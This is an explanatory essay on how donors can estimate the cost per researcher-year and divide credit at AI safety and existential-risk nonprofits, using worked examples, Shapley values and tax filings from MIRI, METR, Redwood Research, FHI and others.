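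A donor may also learn something about people from their willingness to accept low pay. One commenter was more willing to trust Abramovitch with money because he had given away 60 percent of his lifetime earnings and was running a grantmaking fund without a salary. Outsiders struggle to judge how effective an organisation is, but someone who works there unpaid presumably believes in it. Abramovitch replied that he was "by no means poor" and had investments and job offers, so the same sacrifice would have been stronger evidence from someone with no savings. Even then it would be evidence of commitment, and committed people can be wrong about which research matters. A donor who finds this evidence convincing should raise their estimate of what the charity achieves, but they needn't leave the unpaid work out of its cost.

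A commenter also objected to the idea that staff on full market pay contribute nothing. People who join a field because they care about its goals add to the supply of workers and may hold down everyone's pay. In the commenter's example, *N* such people reduce the cost of the field's work from $3 million to $2 million, so each saves the field $1 million ÷ *N*, even though none earns less than the going rate. Measuring forgone pay misses this saving because the market rate used as the benchmark has already fallen.

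### Dividing the credit

Donors and volunteers can both truthfully say that a result would not have happened without them. A case from the same discussion shows the problem this creates. A donor pays for an employee who produces 1 unit of research and supervises a volunteer who produces 1 more. The employee earns the market rate and the charity could easily have hired someone equally good, so only the donor and the volunteer share the credit. Without a supervisor, the volunteer would produce nothing and enjoy some free time instead.

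A person's counterfactual credit is the value of what happened minus the value of what would have happened without them. The charity produced 2 units of research. It would have produced none without the donor and 1 without the volunteer, so the donor's credit is 2 and the volunteer's is 1. These credits add up to 3, which is more than the charity produced. Both are correct, since each measures a different change to the world, but it is a mistake to add them together, as a funder might when totalling the achievements that several groups report.

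The Shapley value divides the credit so that the shares add up to the total. Each participant's share is the amount they add when participants join one at a time, averaged over every possible order. If the donor joins first, the donor adds 1 and the volunteer then adds 1. If the volunteer joins first, the volunteer adds nothing and the donor then adds 2. The donor's share is therefore (1 + 2) ÷ 2 = 1.5, and the volunteer's is (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5.

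For *n* participants, let *v*(*S*) be what a group *S* can produce without the others. Then:

credit of person *i* = sum, over every group *S* that excludes *i*, of [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The factorials give the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before person *i*. No other rule has all four of these properties: the credits add up to the total, people who contribute equally get equal credit, people who never add anything get none, and the credit for two projects together is the sum of the credits for each.

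Hartmann's method gives a different answer because it divides credit in proportion to what each person put in. If the donor gave $100,000 and the volunteer's time was also worth $100,000, each gets half the credit.

| Method | Donor | Volunteer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual credit | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Share of the economic cost | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A donor who accepts that credit should add up to 100 percent therefore still has to choose how to divide it. Hartmann tested the counterfactual method with one employee and 10,000 volunteers, who together produce 10,001 units, and felt it was wrong to credit the donor with all of them. The opposing commenter was willing to give the donor full credit if the donor really had made the whole chain of events possible. The Shapley value gives the donor 5,001 units and each volunteer half a unit, which may not satisfy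 Hartmann either.

Shapley values also depend on whom the analyst includes. Suppose nobody could have replaced the employee in the original case, so the employee counts as a third participant. The donor and the employee then get five-sixths of a unit (0.83) each, and the volunteer gets one-third. The donor's credit falls from 1.5 units to 0.83, although the same gift produced the same research.

Including unsuccessful job applicants can have the opposite effect. If three equally good people who would otherwise be idle apply for a post worth 100 units, the employer gets 75 units of credit and each applicant gets 8.33, including the two turned down. The successful applicant's counterfactual credit is zero, since either of the others would have done as well, yet that person may still be giving up $40,000 in pay. In a field with more good applicants than jobs, forgone pay can therefore be much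 higher than the value a particular employee adds.

### What the volunteer would otherwise have done

So far, the volunteer's only alternative has been to rest. Now let *a* be the value, in units of research, of whatever the volunteer would do instead. The donor's counterfactual credit falls to 2 − *a* and the volunteer's to 1 − *a*. Their Shapley values become 1.5 − *a*/2 and 0.5 − *a*/2, which add up to 2 − *a*, the real gain from the project. The table assumes that $100,000 donated elsewhere pays for 1 unit of research.

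| The volunteer's alternative | *a* | Counterfactual credit (donor, volunteer) | Shapley value (donor, volunteer) | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure | 0 | 2, 1 | 1.5, 0.5 | 2 |
| Earning money and donating $50,000 | 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.25, 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Equally useful work at another institute | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Earning money and donating $200,000 | 2 | 0, −1 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0 |

When the volunteer would have done equally useful work elsewhere, the donor has paid $100,000 for 1 extra unit and the free labour has added nothing. In the last row, the volunteer would have done more good by taking a well-paid job and funding two units of research, so the project adds nothing overall.

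The blogger jefftk left a large technology company in 2022 for a nonprofit, and now works there on early warning of engineered pandemics. *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (jefftk, 2026), an account of the household's spending, reports inflation-adjusted donations of between $184,000 and $440,000 a year in the four updates from 2016 to 2022, and about $77,000 in the 2024 update. jefftk thinks the move was well worth it, because many projects need dedicated people more than they need money. If so, the work is worth more than the donations it replaced, and how much a person can earn is a poor guide to where they can do the most good.

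A donor choosing between projects should normally use counterfactual credit when other people's choices are already settled. Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. If one has already paid for half of the joint project, the other adds 15 units by completing it and only 10 by going elsewhere. A careless Shapley calculation credits the second donor with half of the 15, or 7.5 units. That is less than 10, so a donor who relied on it would choose the worse option. Defenders of the method reply that a payment already made should be treated as fixed, which makes the Shapley value 15 too.

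If neither donor has committed, choosing by counterfactual credit can lead both to fund the joint project, because each expects to claim 15 units. Choosing by Shapley value would lead them to fund separate projects, which would produce 20 units in total. Volunteers raise the same issue. If a retired mathematician will help one institute and no other, a donor can take that help as given. But if graduates volunteer wherever someone funds a supervisor, the donor's choice also determines where they work, so the donor should consider what the graduates could do at each place.

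### The donor's cost, society's cost and the cost of the next unit

In the original case, the $100,000 gift pays for 2 units of research, or $50,000 each. That is a fair description of what the donor's money bought, regardless of the earnings the volunteer gave up.

Society's cost includes the volunteer's time. The research cost society $60,000 per unit if the volunteer gave up leisure worth $20,000, and $100,000 per unit if the volunteer gave up a job paying $100,000. An individual donor may reasonably not care who bore that cost, but a foundation that funds several institutes has more reason to care, because the institutes may recruit from the same small pool. A volunteer who leaves one of its institutes for another lowers the cash cost per unit at the second but reduces output at the first.

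The cost of the next unit depends on whether another volunteer is available. A second gift of $100,000 also pays for 2 units if one is. Otherwise it pays only for the employee's 1 unit, and the cost per unit doubles to $100,000. Abramovitch and Austin acknowledged that they had measured average cost-effectiveness and that donors probably need the marginal figure. Spartz, for example, may now need a salary too, in which case another year of the same video output would require $200,000 instead of $100,000.

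Existing free labour can also run out. In January 2025, jefftk asked their nonprofit employer for a pay cut of $15,000 a year, or 10 percent (*Voluntary Salary Reduction*, 2025). By August the cut had grown to $135,000 a year, or 75 percent of a salary of about $180,000. In early 2026, jefftk ended the arrangement to have more choice about where to donate. The employer's annual pay bill for jefftk therefore rose from about $45,000 to about $180,000, with no change in the job.

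This is an unusually clear case of forgone pay as a donation, because the employer would have paid the full salary, so nobody has to guess the market rate. Taking a pay cut is also more tax-efficient than earning the money and donating it. But jefftk did not want such cuts to become normal, because people often work best at one organisation while another could make better use of their money, and junior staff without savings might feel pressure to give up pay they need.

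A donor who plans to support an organisation for several years can estimate how much more its work would cost if low pay ended. Suppose a charity spends $400,000 a year and produces 4 units of research. Its two founders take $35,000 each and could earn $90,000 elsewhere, so its cash cost is $100,000 per unit and its economic cost, leaving out on-costs, is $127,500. If the founders stay on the same terms for three years, the donor keeps paying $100,000 per unit. If they leave after the first year and their replacements want market pay, the charity needs $1.42 million for 12 units, or about $118,000 each. The donor would then pay the full economic cost in the last two years, so even a donor who doesn't care about the cost to society has a reason to calculate it.

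## What budgets and filings show at independent nonprofits

To make these calculations for a real organisation, a donor needs to know its spending and how many person-years its staff worked. American nonprofits publish their spending on Form 990 and often in audited accounts. Neither has to include full-time equivalents, and the form's employee count includes everyone on the payroll at any point in the year. The donor therefore has to estimate the person-years, and a poor estimate can change the result by more than $100,000.

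### From a tax return to a cost per person

Donors can check MIRI's 2024 tax return against its audited accounts. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025) lists total expenses of $6,508,701, while its *Financial Statements* for 2025, which include the previous year for comparison, list $6,481,120 for 2024. The difference matches the $27,580 that MIRI paid in investment fees, which the tax return counts as an expense and the accounts subtract from investment income.

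MIRI employed 28 people during 2024 and reported no volunteers, so it spent about $232,000 per employee. This probably understates the cost of a person-year, because someone who left in February counts as much as someone who stayed until December. The return also shows that 15 people received more than $100,000 in reportable pay. Some of the other 13 may have been junior, part-time or employed for only part of the year. If the 15 worked full-time all year and the other 13 averaged half a year of full-time work each, MIRI had 21.5 FTE and spent about $303,000 per FTE.

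The form also gives hours and pay for officers, board members and the best-paid employees. At MIRI, 12 paid people worked 40 hours a week, and three unpaid board members worked one hour each, too little to affect the calculation. Jimmy Rintjema, the chief financial officer, has nothing in the column for pay reported on US wage and contractor forms but $117,221 in the column for other compensation, so anyone who read only the first of these columns would conclude that Rintjema worked full time for free. Rintjema may also be missing from the count of 28, which comes from the same wage forms.

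To find the cost of a researcher-year, a donor has to separate research from everything else. MIRI attributed $3,249,354 to research, $1,758,513 to outreach, $1,478,404 to management and $22,430 to fundraising. If the $280,536 it gave away in grants all came out of the research budget, its own research cost $2,968,818, or 63 percent of programme spending excluding grants. Adding 63 percent of management and fundraising brings the total to about $3.91 million. That would be $391,000 per researcher-year with ten full-time researchers and $279,000 with 14, but the tax return doesn't give the number of researchers. The split between categories is also partly judgement, since MIRI's managers allocate salaries by estimating how staff spent their time.

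### What to take out

Grants to others are the clearest example of spending that has little to do with the cost of employing someone, because they support people who are not in the headcount. Excluding them lowers MIRI's 2024 cost per employee from $232,000 to $222,000. This adjustment is uncertain because the comparison column in the 2025 accounts shows a lower total for 2024 grants, $119,058. MIRI or its accountants evidently classified some of the payments differently.

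Large events and campaigns can distort the figure much more. In 2025, MIRI launched the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its total spending rose 18 percent to $7,655,642, while its spending on salaries fell 10 percent. Most of the increase was in three categories:

| Category | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract services | $738,565 | $1,459,969 |
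| Advertising | $250 | $350,309 |
| Conferences | $37,502 | $165,612 |

Together, these three categories grew by $1.2 million. Without that growth, MIRI would have spent $6.46 million in 2025, slightly less than the year before. Because the extra money paid for a book launch, dividing total spending by staff would wrongly suggest that MIRI's people had become much more expensive.

Contractors' fees need more care than advertising costs. MIRI spent $233,104 on contract services for research in 2025, and some of that may have paid for work that an employee would otherwise have done. An analyst who includes these fees in the total should also include the contractors' hours in the person-years. If the hours are unknown, as they usually are, it is better to leave out both. Counting the fees without the hours makes a researcher-year look too expensive, which is the opposite of the error with institute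 B's volunteers, whose hours were counted at no cost.

Equipment causes a different problem, because accountants spread its cost over several years. MIRI bought $340,156 of fixed assets in 2024, but its expenses for that year include only $32,332 of depreciation. A donor who subtracted the whole purchase as a one-off would remove money that was never in the total. Subtracting depreciation and adding purchases gives a figure closer to cash cost. This raises the 2024 figure from $6.48 million to $6.79 million and lowers the 2025 figure from $7.66 million to $7.55 million.

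Some income should also be subtracted from the cost. MIRI received $243,975 in 2025 for sharing its office, about half of what it spent on rent and occupancy. Other people used that space, so attributing all of the rent to MIRI's own staff would overstate their cost.

All of these documents appear months after the year they cover. MIRI signed its 2024 return in November 2025, and its auditors completed the 2025 accounts in July 2026. According to MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*, the accounts for 2026 will appear in late 2027. For the current year a donor has to use a budget, and even a budget from the end of the year can be wrong. In *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, which closed on 31 December, MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, but the audited total was 8 percent higher.

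The same appeal gives a median budget projection of $8 million for 2026, with an upper end above $10 million. About $5.4 million of the median is for people, including $0.6 million to $1 million for new hires. The remaining third covers programmes and running costs, so dividing the whole budget by the number of staff would give a figure about 50 percent above average pay and on-costs per person.

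### How $333,000 per head became $142,000

In 2019, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that $6 million for 18 staff at MIRI, or about $333,000 each, seemed "quite high in absolute terms", and asked why spending had grown so much since 2018. MIRI's chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, replied that the organisation had 30 staff and that most of the growth since 2017 came from doubling its size. With 30 staff, $6 million is $200,000 each, about $133,000 less than the commenter's figure.

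Dividing by 30 slightly understates the cost per person, because eight of the 30 joined during 2019. Bourgon said their start dates clustered around the middle of the year. If nobody left, MIRI began the year with 22 staff and averaged 26. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a summary of MIRI's tax returns, lists actual expenses for 2019 of $6,050,067, or about $233,000 per person. Bourgon's figures left out AI Impacts, a research project with its own restricted funding. If the tax return includes that project's costs, $233,000 is a little too high.

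The commenter then tried to work out pay alone from MIRI's plans for 2020, which included $3.56 million for research personnel, $1.4 million for general personnel and $0.51 million for new researchers. The total of $5.47 million, divided among 30 employees, came to about $182,000 each.

Bourgon explained that this was an overestimate, because the money would also pay for people not among the 30. The $0.51 million was for researchers MIRI had yet to hire, the general budget assumed one new operations employee, and the research budget included interns and contractors. The commenter therefore subtracted the $0.51 million and a guess of $0.56 million for interns and contractors, and added the operations hire to the headcount. That left $4.4 million for 31 people, or about $142,000 each, which Bourgon accepted as "a reasonably good estimate".

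The $142,000 covers salaries and on-costs but no overhead. MIRI also expected to spend about $0.8 million on what it called the cost of doing business, and rent made up just over half of that. Including it raises the figure to $168,000.

| Calculation | Result | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $6 million ÷ 18 | $333,000 | All expected 2019 spending, with 12 staff missing |
| $6.05 million ÷ 30 | $202,000 | All actual 2019 spending, with mid-year hires counted as full years |
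| $6.05 million ÷ 26 | $233,000 | All actual 2019 spending, with average staff |
| $5.47 million ÷ 30 | $182,000 | Planned 2020 pay, including future hires, interns and contractors |
| $4.4 million ÷ 31 | $142,000 | Planned 2020 pay and on-costs for employees only |
| $5.2 million ÷ 31 | $168,000 | The same, plus rent and other running costs |

Of these figures, $233,000 is the best estimate of what MIRI spent to keep one person working for a year, while $142,000 is a better estimate of what the average employee cost in pay. Both include operations staff as well as researchers, so neither is the cost of a researcher-year.

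Pay also varies widely around the averages. According to ProPublica, MIRI paid $3.21 million in salaries in 2019 to an average of 26 staff, or about $124,000 each. Edward Kmett earned $428,513, while the other 25 averaged about $111,000. The cost to a donor of funding MIRI's next hire would therefore have depended on the kind of researcher it was looking for.

### Figures from recent filings and budgets

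Few organisations provide enough information for a donor to repeat this exercise. ProPublica's summaries of tax returns omit the number of employees, which is on the first page of the full return. They do include total expenses and the pay of senior staff, which are often enough to show why dividing expenses by the number of employees would be misleading.

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are at risk of losing control of advanced AI systems. It spent $8,234,524 in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. A related organisation also paid six of METR's senior people a total of $457,601 that year. METR's net assets at the end of 2024 equalled its surplus for the year, so it apparently began the year with no net assets, and the payments may date from before it had its own payroll. If the six were doing METR's work, METR's expenses understate the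 cost of that work. If they were working for the related organisation, some of them supplied METR with less than a full person-year.

In late 2026, METR's website listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leadership and policy team. Dividing METR's 2024 expenses by those 32 people gives a plausible $257,000 each, but the figure is unreliable because the staff count is from almost two years after the expenses. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, more than eight times what it spent in all of 2024.

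Spending at Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, can be far higher than its payroll. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* lists expenses of $12.8 million in 2022, $12.6 million in 2023 and $2.9 million in 2024. In 2022, Redwood's senior staff included a head of operations for Constellation, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers, so some of the money supported people at other organisations. In 2024, salaries made up only a quarter of spending, and nearly all of that went to three people, one of whom left in July. Dividing total expenses by their roughly 2.6 person-years gives $1.1 million per person-year, which is clearly not what a Redwood researcher costs. The $2.2 million that didn't go to salaries may have paid for contractors who also did research.

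Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, a discussion site, and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. The venue cost about $3.6 million in 2025, including $1 million in mortgage interest, and earned about $3.2 million. Lightcone spent about $1.7 million on its other projects and also paid $1 million in interest deferred from 2024. Its total spending was therefore about $6.3 million, or $3.1 million after subtracting the venue's income. Neither total gives a sensible cost per person, since most of the money went on a building. The $1.7 million for other projects is a better starting point, if the donor can find out how many people worked on them.

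Some groups file no tax return of their own because they operate under a larger charity's legal status. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small think tank, has operated under Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs. MATS operated under the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative before it incorporated, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*. A donor has to ask such a group for its budget, because the sponsor's return combines the group's costs with those of other projects.

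A few fundraising appeals give FTE alongside cost. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, published two budgets for 2026 in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). The baseline was $4.1 million for 12.93 FTE, or about $317,000 each, and the expanded version was $5.1 million for 16.02 FTE, or about $318,000 each. The additional 3.09 FTE cost $1 million, or about $324,000 each, but Forethought rounded both totals to the nearest $100,000, so the true figure could be anywhere from about $290,000 to $360,000. *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?* describes a much lower budget per person at Apart Research, which also works on AI safety. It gives a 12-month total of $954,800 for 8 FTE, or about $119,000 each, of which $86,400 is pay.

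| Organisation | Period | Expenses | FTE or headcount | Cost per person | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2024 | $6,508,701 | 28 employed during the year | $232,000 | Treats part-year staff as full-year |
| MIRI | 2025 | $7,655,642 | – | – | Includes a book launch |
| METR | 2024 | $8,234,524 | – | – | Related organisation paid some staff |
| Redwood Research | 2024 | $2,922,498 | – | – | Three-quarters of spending is not salaries |
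| Lightcone Infrastructure | 2025 | About $6.3 million | – | – | Mostly the cost of a venue |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | – | – | – | – | Has worked under another charity's return |
| Forethought | 2026 budget | $4.1 million | 12.93 FTE | $317,000 | A plan, with all staff counted |
| Apart Research | 12-month budget | $954,800 | 8 FTE | $119,000 | A plan that depended on fundraising |

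The only two figures in the table that use FTE differ by a factor of 2.7. Part of the gap may arise because Forethought's budget covers programme expenses that could support people outside its staff. The groups may also hire in different markets. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR needs people who might otherwise work at leading AI companies, so it has to compete with those companies on pay. An organisation that needs such people may have a high cost per person without being wasteful. The table can't show whether Apart is more efficient than Forethought or hires people with different skills in cheaper places.

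### Larks's annual reviews

From 2016 to 2021, a forum writer known as Larks published a long annual review of AI safety organisations for donors. Larks read the research each organisation had produced in the past 12 months, judged its quality and compared it with the organisation's budget to estimate average cost-effectiveness. Larks also compared each organisation's reserves with its planned spending to see how urgently it needed money.

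This went further than a cost per person-year because it considered what the money had produced, but it depended on the same patchy data. When Larks wrote the 2021 review, Oxford University had apparently barred the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from fundraising, and the institute could not share its finances. Larks could only guess that its budget was "relatively large". Without a budget, a reviewer cannot judge an organisation's cost-effectiveness, however good its papers are.

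Output was also hard to measure. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, produced so many papers that Larks covered only a sample, whereas a small group with one report would have had all of its work reviewed. Several institutes also worked on risks other than AI. For example, Larks had not read FHI's papers on biological risk, although FHI's budget paid for them too. When an analyst compares a whole budget with part of the output, a broad institute looks worse than one that works only on AI. Joint papers were also hard to attribute, and Larks listed them under the first author's organisation.

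One donor relied on the 2020 edition of the reviews to assess several organisations quickly during a matching campaign, and another said it had made them more inclined to give to a particular fund. But Larks heard about such cases only occasionally, sometimes years later. In a reply to Eevee's *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (2023), Larks said that the reviews had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" and that it was never clear how many people they helped. Posts that took much less effort got as much approval on the forum. Austin, from the funding platform Manifund, offered to consider paying for the earlier reviews or commissioning new ones for 2022 and 2023.

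Other replies to Eevee suggested reasons why nobody had set up a permanent replacement. Ozzie Gooen pointed out that a few large funders supplied most of the money, while GiveWell exists mainly for many smaller donors. Gooen also thought that candid evaluation was scarce because people in the field were friendly with one another. Jason argued that evaluators work best when charities have a track record and do much the same thing from year to year. Existential-risk groups often meet neither condition. MIRI, for example, changed from technical research to public outreach.

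There was more disagreement about whether anyone could measure the results. CEvans argued that work on the long-term future has no concrete feedback, so an evaluator could do little better than judge people's records and reasoning. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics, replied that his project could test intermediate steps, such as how well it identifies known viruses in sequencing data. CEvans agreed this was useful for comparing similar projects, but said it didn't show how much each one reduced the risk of catastrophe.

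Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at a fund that supports such projects, thought that even rough numbers would help. As an example, he estimated the value of a year of research by an average MATS participant. He assumed that the field had supplied 3,000 person-years so far, that this work had solved 1 percent of the alignment problem (how to make advanced AI pursue human values), and that a complete solution would be half of what humanity needs to survive. On these assumptions, one person-year reduces the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 3,000, or about 1.7 in a million. At $150,000 per researcher-year, a donor would pay about $90,000 for each one-in-a-million reduction.

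Larsen called the estimate terrible, though better than nothing. He first calculated the field's size as 1,000 person-years, then raised it to 3,000 because the first figure seemed low. Using 1,000 would triple the value of each year. In a comparison of two organisations that do similar research, however, errors in the field's estimated size cancel out, and the difference in their costs remains.

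Better data would require organisations to publish more, and some don't want donors who ask for details. When asked for its outputs and budgets, a MIRI employee said that the organisation publishes some of this information in some years. MIRI mainly seeks supporters who will fund a variety of experiments without a detailed justification for each. The employee added that donors who want to buy a specific, known product should give less to MIRI.

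### Computing and AI agents

Research organisations now pay for computing power to run AI agents, which are systems that can carry out multi-step tasks on their own, such as writing code or running experiments. This raises total spending without adding person-years. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, lists a $600,000 grant from Coefficient Giving in July 2026 for computing alone (*Funders*). A donor who divided that grant by a typical cost per researcher-year would count several researcher-years that the grant was not meant to fund.

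Computing can greatly increase the cost of a researcher-year at a small organisation. The imaginary institute spends $1,080,000 a year and has 7 FTE researchers, so each researcher-year costs about $154,000. If it also spends $600,000 on computing, the figure rises to $240,000, with no change in salaries or rent. To bring the cost per unit of research back to $154,000, the computing would have to produce as much research as 3.9 additional researchers would.

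Cost per researcher-year can rise when an organisation becomes more efficient. If the institute replaced two full-time researchers, who together cost $216,000 in pay and on-costs, with $100,000 of AI agents that did the same work equally well, its spending would fall to $964,000 and each unit of research would cost 11 percent less. But only five FTE researchers would remain, so the cost per researcher-year would rise to $192,800. A donor who ranked institutes by that measure would rate this one worse after the change.

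One solution is to exclude computing from the cost of a researcher-year and report it separately. At the institute with the $600,000 grant, this gives $154,000 per researcher-year plus about $86,000 of computing for each researcher. The donor can then compare the institute's staff costs with those of an older institute that used few AI tools, and ask what the computing produced. Counting AI agents as researchers would require a rate for converting their work into researcher-years. That rate would differ between writing code and choosing a research question, and it would change with every new model.

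Published accounts rarely allow this separation. Form 990 has a line for information technology, but it can combine research computing with ordinary office software. MIRI's audited accounts have no such line. Some of these costs might be in office expenses, which nearly doubled from $181,755 in 2024 to $361,803 in 2025, but a donor would have to ask MIRI how much of that paid for AI.

Some organisations get computing free, which makes them look cheaper in the same way as volunteers do. OpenAI gave MATS access to ChatGPT Pro and its coding agent Codex in March 2026, and MATS listed the gift as a non-cash donation worth an estimated $120,000. METR accepts no money from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. (Tokens are the units of text by which companies charge for their models.)

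A donor considering METR's next project needs to know what METR would have to spend on tokens. It would spend nothing if the companies supply more tokens on the same terms, and would pay full price if they don't.

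## What university institutes charge and what they get free

METR gets free tokens from AI companies, and institutes inside universities get free or cheap resources from their hosts, which may include offices, libraries and administrators. Academics on another employer's payroll may also help with the research. The university charges for some of what it provides, under rules that depend on who is paying. A donor comparing a university institute with an independent nonprofit has to find out which costs the university passes on and which it absorbs.

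### Sotala's comparison

In *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, Kaj Sotala (2011) tried to work out which of two organisations would make better use of donations: FHI, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed at Oxford, or the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), the nonprofit that later became MIRI.

FHI's report on the period highlighted 22 journal articles and counted 34 book chapters and 95 talks. Sotala found 15 papers from the Singularity Institute, only one of which had citations. But the Singularity Institute had also started LessWrong, run a large annual conference and employed Eliezer Yudkowsky while he wrote about a million words of essays on rationality. Sotala thought FHI's record was more impressive overall, though less focused on AI.

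Sotala also wanted to know the budgets, reasoning that an organisation with three times the money should achieve three times as much. The Singularity Institute's revenue was $426,000 in 2008 and $628,000 in 2009. Nobody in the discussion could find a total for FHI, so the commenter David Althaus estimated one. According to FHI's annual report, about half of its budget came from Oxford's James Martin 21st Century School and half from philanthropists, whose donations were about £231,000 for the year from October 2008. Althaus doubled this to get £462,000, or about $711,000.

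Later figures suggest that the estimate is reasonable for FHI's income but may be somewhat high. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) puts the Martin School's original funding at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. That is roughly £190,000 to £220,000 a year, a little less than the £231,000 that Althaus assumed. Private individuals gave FHI £760,000 before 2016, so the donations of 2008-09 were either unusually large or included money for later years.

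The Singularity Institute's figures have a different weakness, which is that they measure revenue instead of spending. The institute paid salaries to three people in both 2008 and 2009, and its revenue per salaried person rose 47 percent, from $142,000 to about $209,000. But *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a prospective donor's review of the institute's tax filings, reports that it ran a deficit in 2008 and a surplus in 2009, and that it spent less in 2009. Its cost per salaried person therefore fell. Some of the money also went on the conference, which had cost about $100,000 in 2007.

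On these figures, FHI had about 1.35 times the Singularity Institute's average annual revenue and produced 3.7 times as many articles, chapters and papers. That favours FHI on academic output, but it leaves out the Singularity Institute's essays and LessWrong, which Sotala thought might matter more than all the papers from both organisations.

### Two researchers or eight

FHI's cost per researcher is even less certain than its budget. In its report, FHI complained of being short-staffed. One research fellow, Rebecca Roache, had been on maternity leave for a year, and another, Eric Mandelbaum, had been in the job for only two months. For half of the two-year period, the research staff consisted of Bostrom and Anders Sandberg.

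FHI also had about five research associates, whom it did not pay. Carl Shulman, who had written papers for the Singularity Institute, explained in the comments that George Mason University paid Robin Hanson's salary and an Oxford college paid Toby Ord's. He added that in some cases money went from the associate to FHI.

| Researchers counted | FTE assumed | Cost per researcher-year |
|---|---|---|
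| Bostrom and Sandberg only | 2 | £231,000 ($356,000) |
| Three salaried researchers | 3 | £154,000 ($237,000) |
| Three salaried researchers, and five associates giving a tenth of their time | 3.5 | £132,000 ($203,000) |
| Bostrom and three other salaried researchers | 4 | £116,000 ($178,000) |
| Three salaried researchers, and five associates counted as full-time | 8 | £58,000 ($89,000) |

The highest figure is four times the lowest, although the budget is the same in every row. With two researchers, FHI's cost looks far higher than the Singularity Institute's $142,000 to $209,000, but with eight it looks much lower than the Institute's cost in either year.

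Sandberg recalls three salaried researchers besides the director in the early years, so FHI most likely had three or four paid researchers in 2008-09. That puts the cost of a researcher-year at £116,000 to £154,000, if FHI spent the whole £462,000. The two-researcher figure is a poor estimate because it probably combines one year's budget with the next year's staff, since Roache's leave seems to have fallen mainly in 2009-10. The eight-researcher figure is also poor because it treats people with full-time jobs elsewhere as if they worked only for FHI.

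The associates resemble the volunteers at institute B, except that another employer pays for their time. If FHI's publication list includes their work, an analyst who divides FHI's budget by its publications will credit FHI's donors with research that George Mason University or an Oxford college partly funded. A donor can avoid this by counting only papers with an author on FHI's payroll, or by adding the cost of the associates' hours to the budget at the rates their own universities pay. Either method requires knowing how much each associate did for FHI, and Sotala's sources don't include that information.

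Associates also use some of the institute's resources. In 2014, FHI paid only nine researchers, but its two project managers, half-time administrator and half-time personal assistant supported 16 researchers, associates and regular collaborators. Part of the apparent overhead for the nine was therefore the cost of supporting the other seven.

### The price of one more postdoc

A new gift to FHI would have funded research at the cost of adding a researcher, not at the average of £154,000. Shulman said the last figure he had heard for a two-year postdoctoral post was $200,000, including salary, benefits, office space, support services and travel. At $100,000 a year, the next researcher would have cost less than half the three-researcher average of $237,000. FHI probably would not have had to offer more than its usual salary, since it had recently chosen Mandelbaum from over 170 applicants.

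FHI's own figures from three years later are similar. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) records an interview with the manager who ran much of the institute's daily business. Beckstead also worked at FHI and warned readers that this might have biased his questions. Ó hÉigeartaigh estimated that a researcher-year cost about £55,000 for salary, national insurance, pension, rent and bare essentials, or about £77,000 with travel, workshops and a share of administrators' and supervisors' time. Shulman's $100,000 is about £65,000 at the exchange rate Althaus used, roughly midway between these estimates.

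£77,000 is the better figure for a donor to use because FHI was already short of operations staff, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, and a researcher hired on £55,000 would have taken support away from the others. The £77,000 figure is also close to that year's average of £78,000 per researcher, based on a budget of about £700,000 and nine researchers. Dividing by all 12 paid staff would give £58,000.

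Starting a new centre costs more per researcher than adding a postdoc to an existing one. The same interview covers the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which was then being set up at Cambridge. Employing one postdoc would cost CSER £70,000 a year, of which it had a commitment for £50,000 and needed another £20,000. It needed £1.5 million to £2 million to employ a full-time director, four postdocs and a half-time administrator for three years. That is £125,000 to £167,000 per postdoc-year, about twice the cost of the single postdoc.

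Shulman also guessed that FHI got one researcher as good as Sandberg or Ord from every two or three hires. If the other hires contributed nothing to reducing existential risk, a year of such a researcher's work cost $200,000 to $300,000, not $100,000. That assumption is harsh, since an average researcher may still do some useful work.

Short contracts reduce the cost of hiring mistakes. Sandberg says FHI relied on two- or three-year contracts because dismissing anyone at Oxford was nearly impossible, and estimates that it offered extensions to about 30 percent of its hires. Suppose FHI hires three people for two years each, then keeps the best for another four and lets the others go. It pays for ten researcher-years at $100,000 each and gets six from the best researcher. Each of those six years costs about $167,000, compared with $300,000 if all three people leave after two years.

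Bostrom gave a more general warning when someone asked what fraction of extra donations would produce a dollar's worth of research that people worried about AI would consider relevant. He answered "a high fraction", but said "a dollar's worth of research" was not well defined, because the value a dollar produces depends so much on who receives it. He thought the fraction could exceed one if FHI's conferences and discussions drew other researchers into the field.

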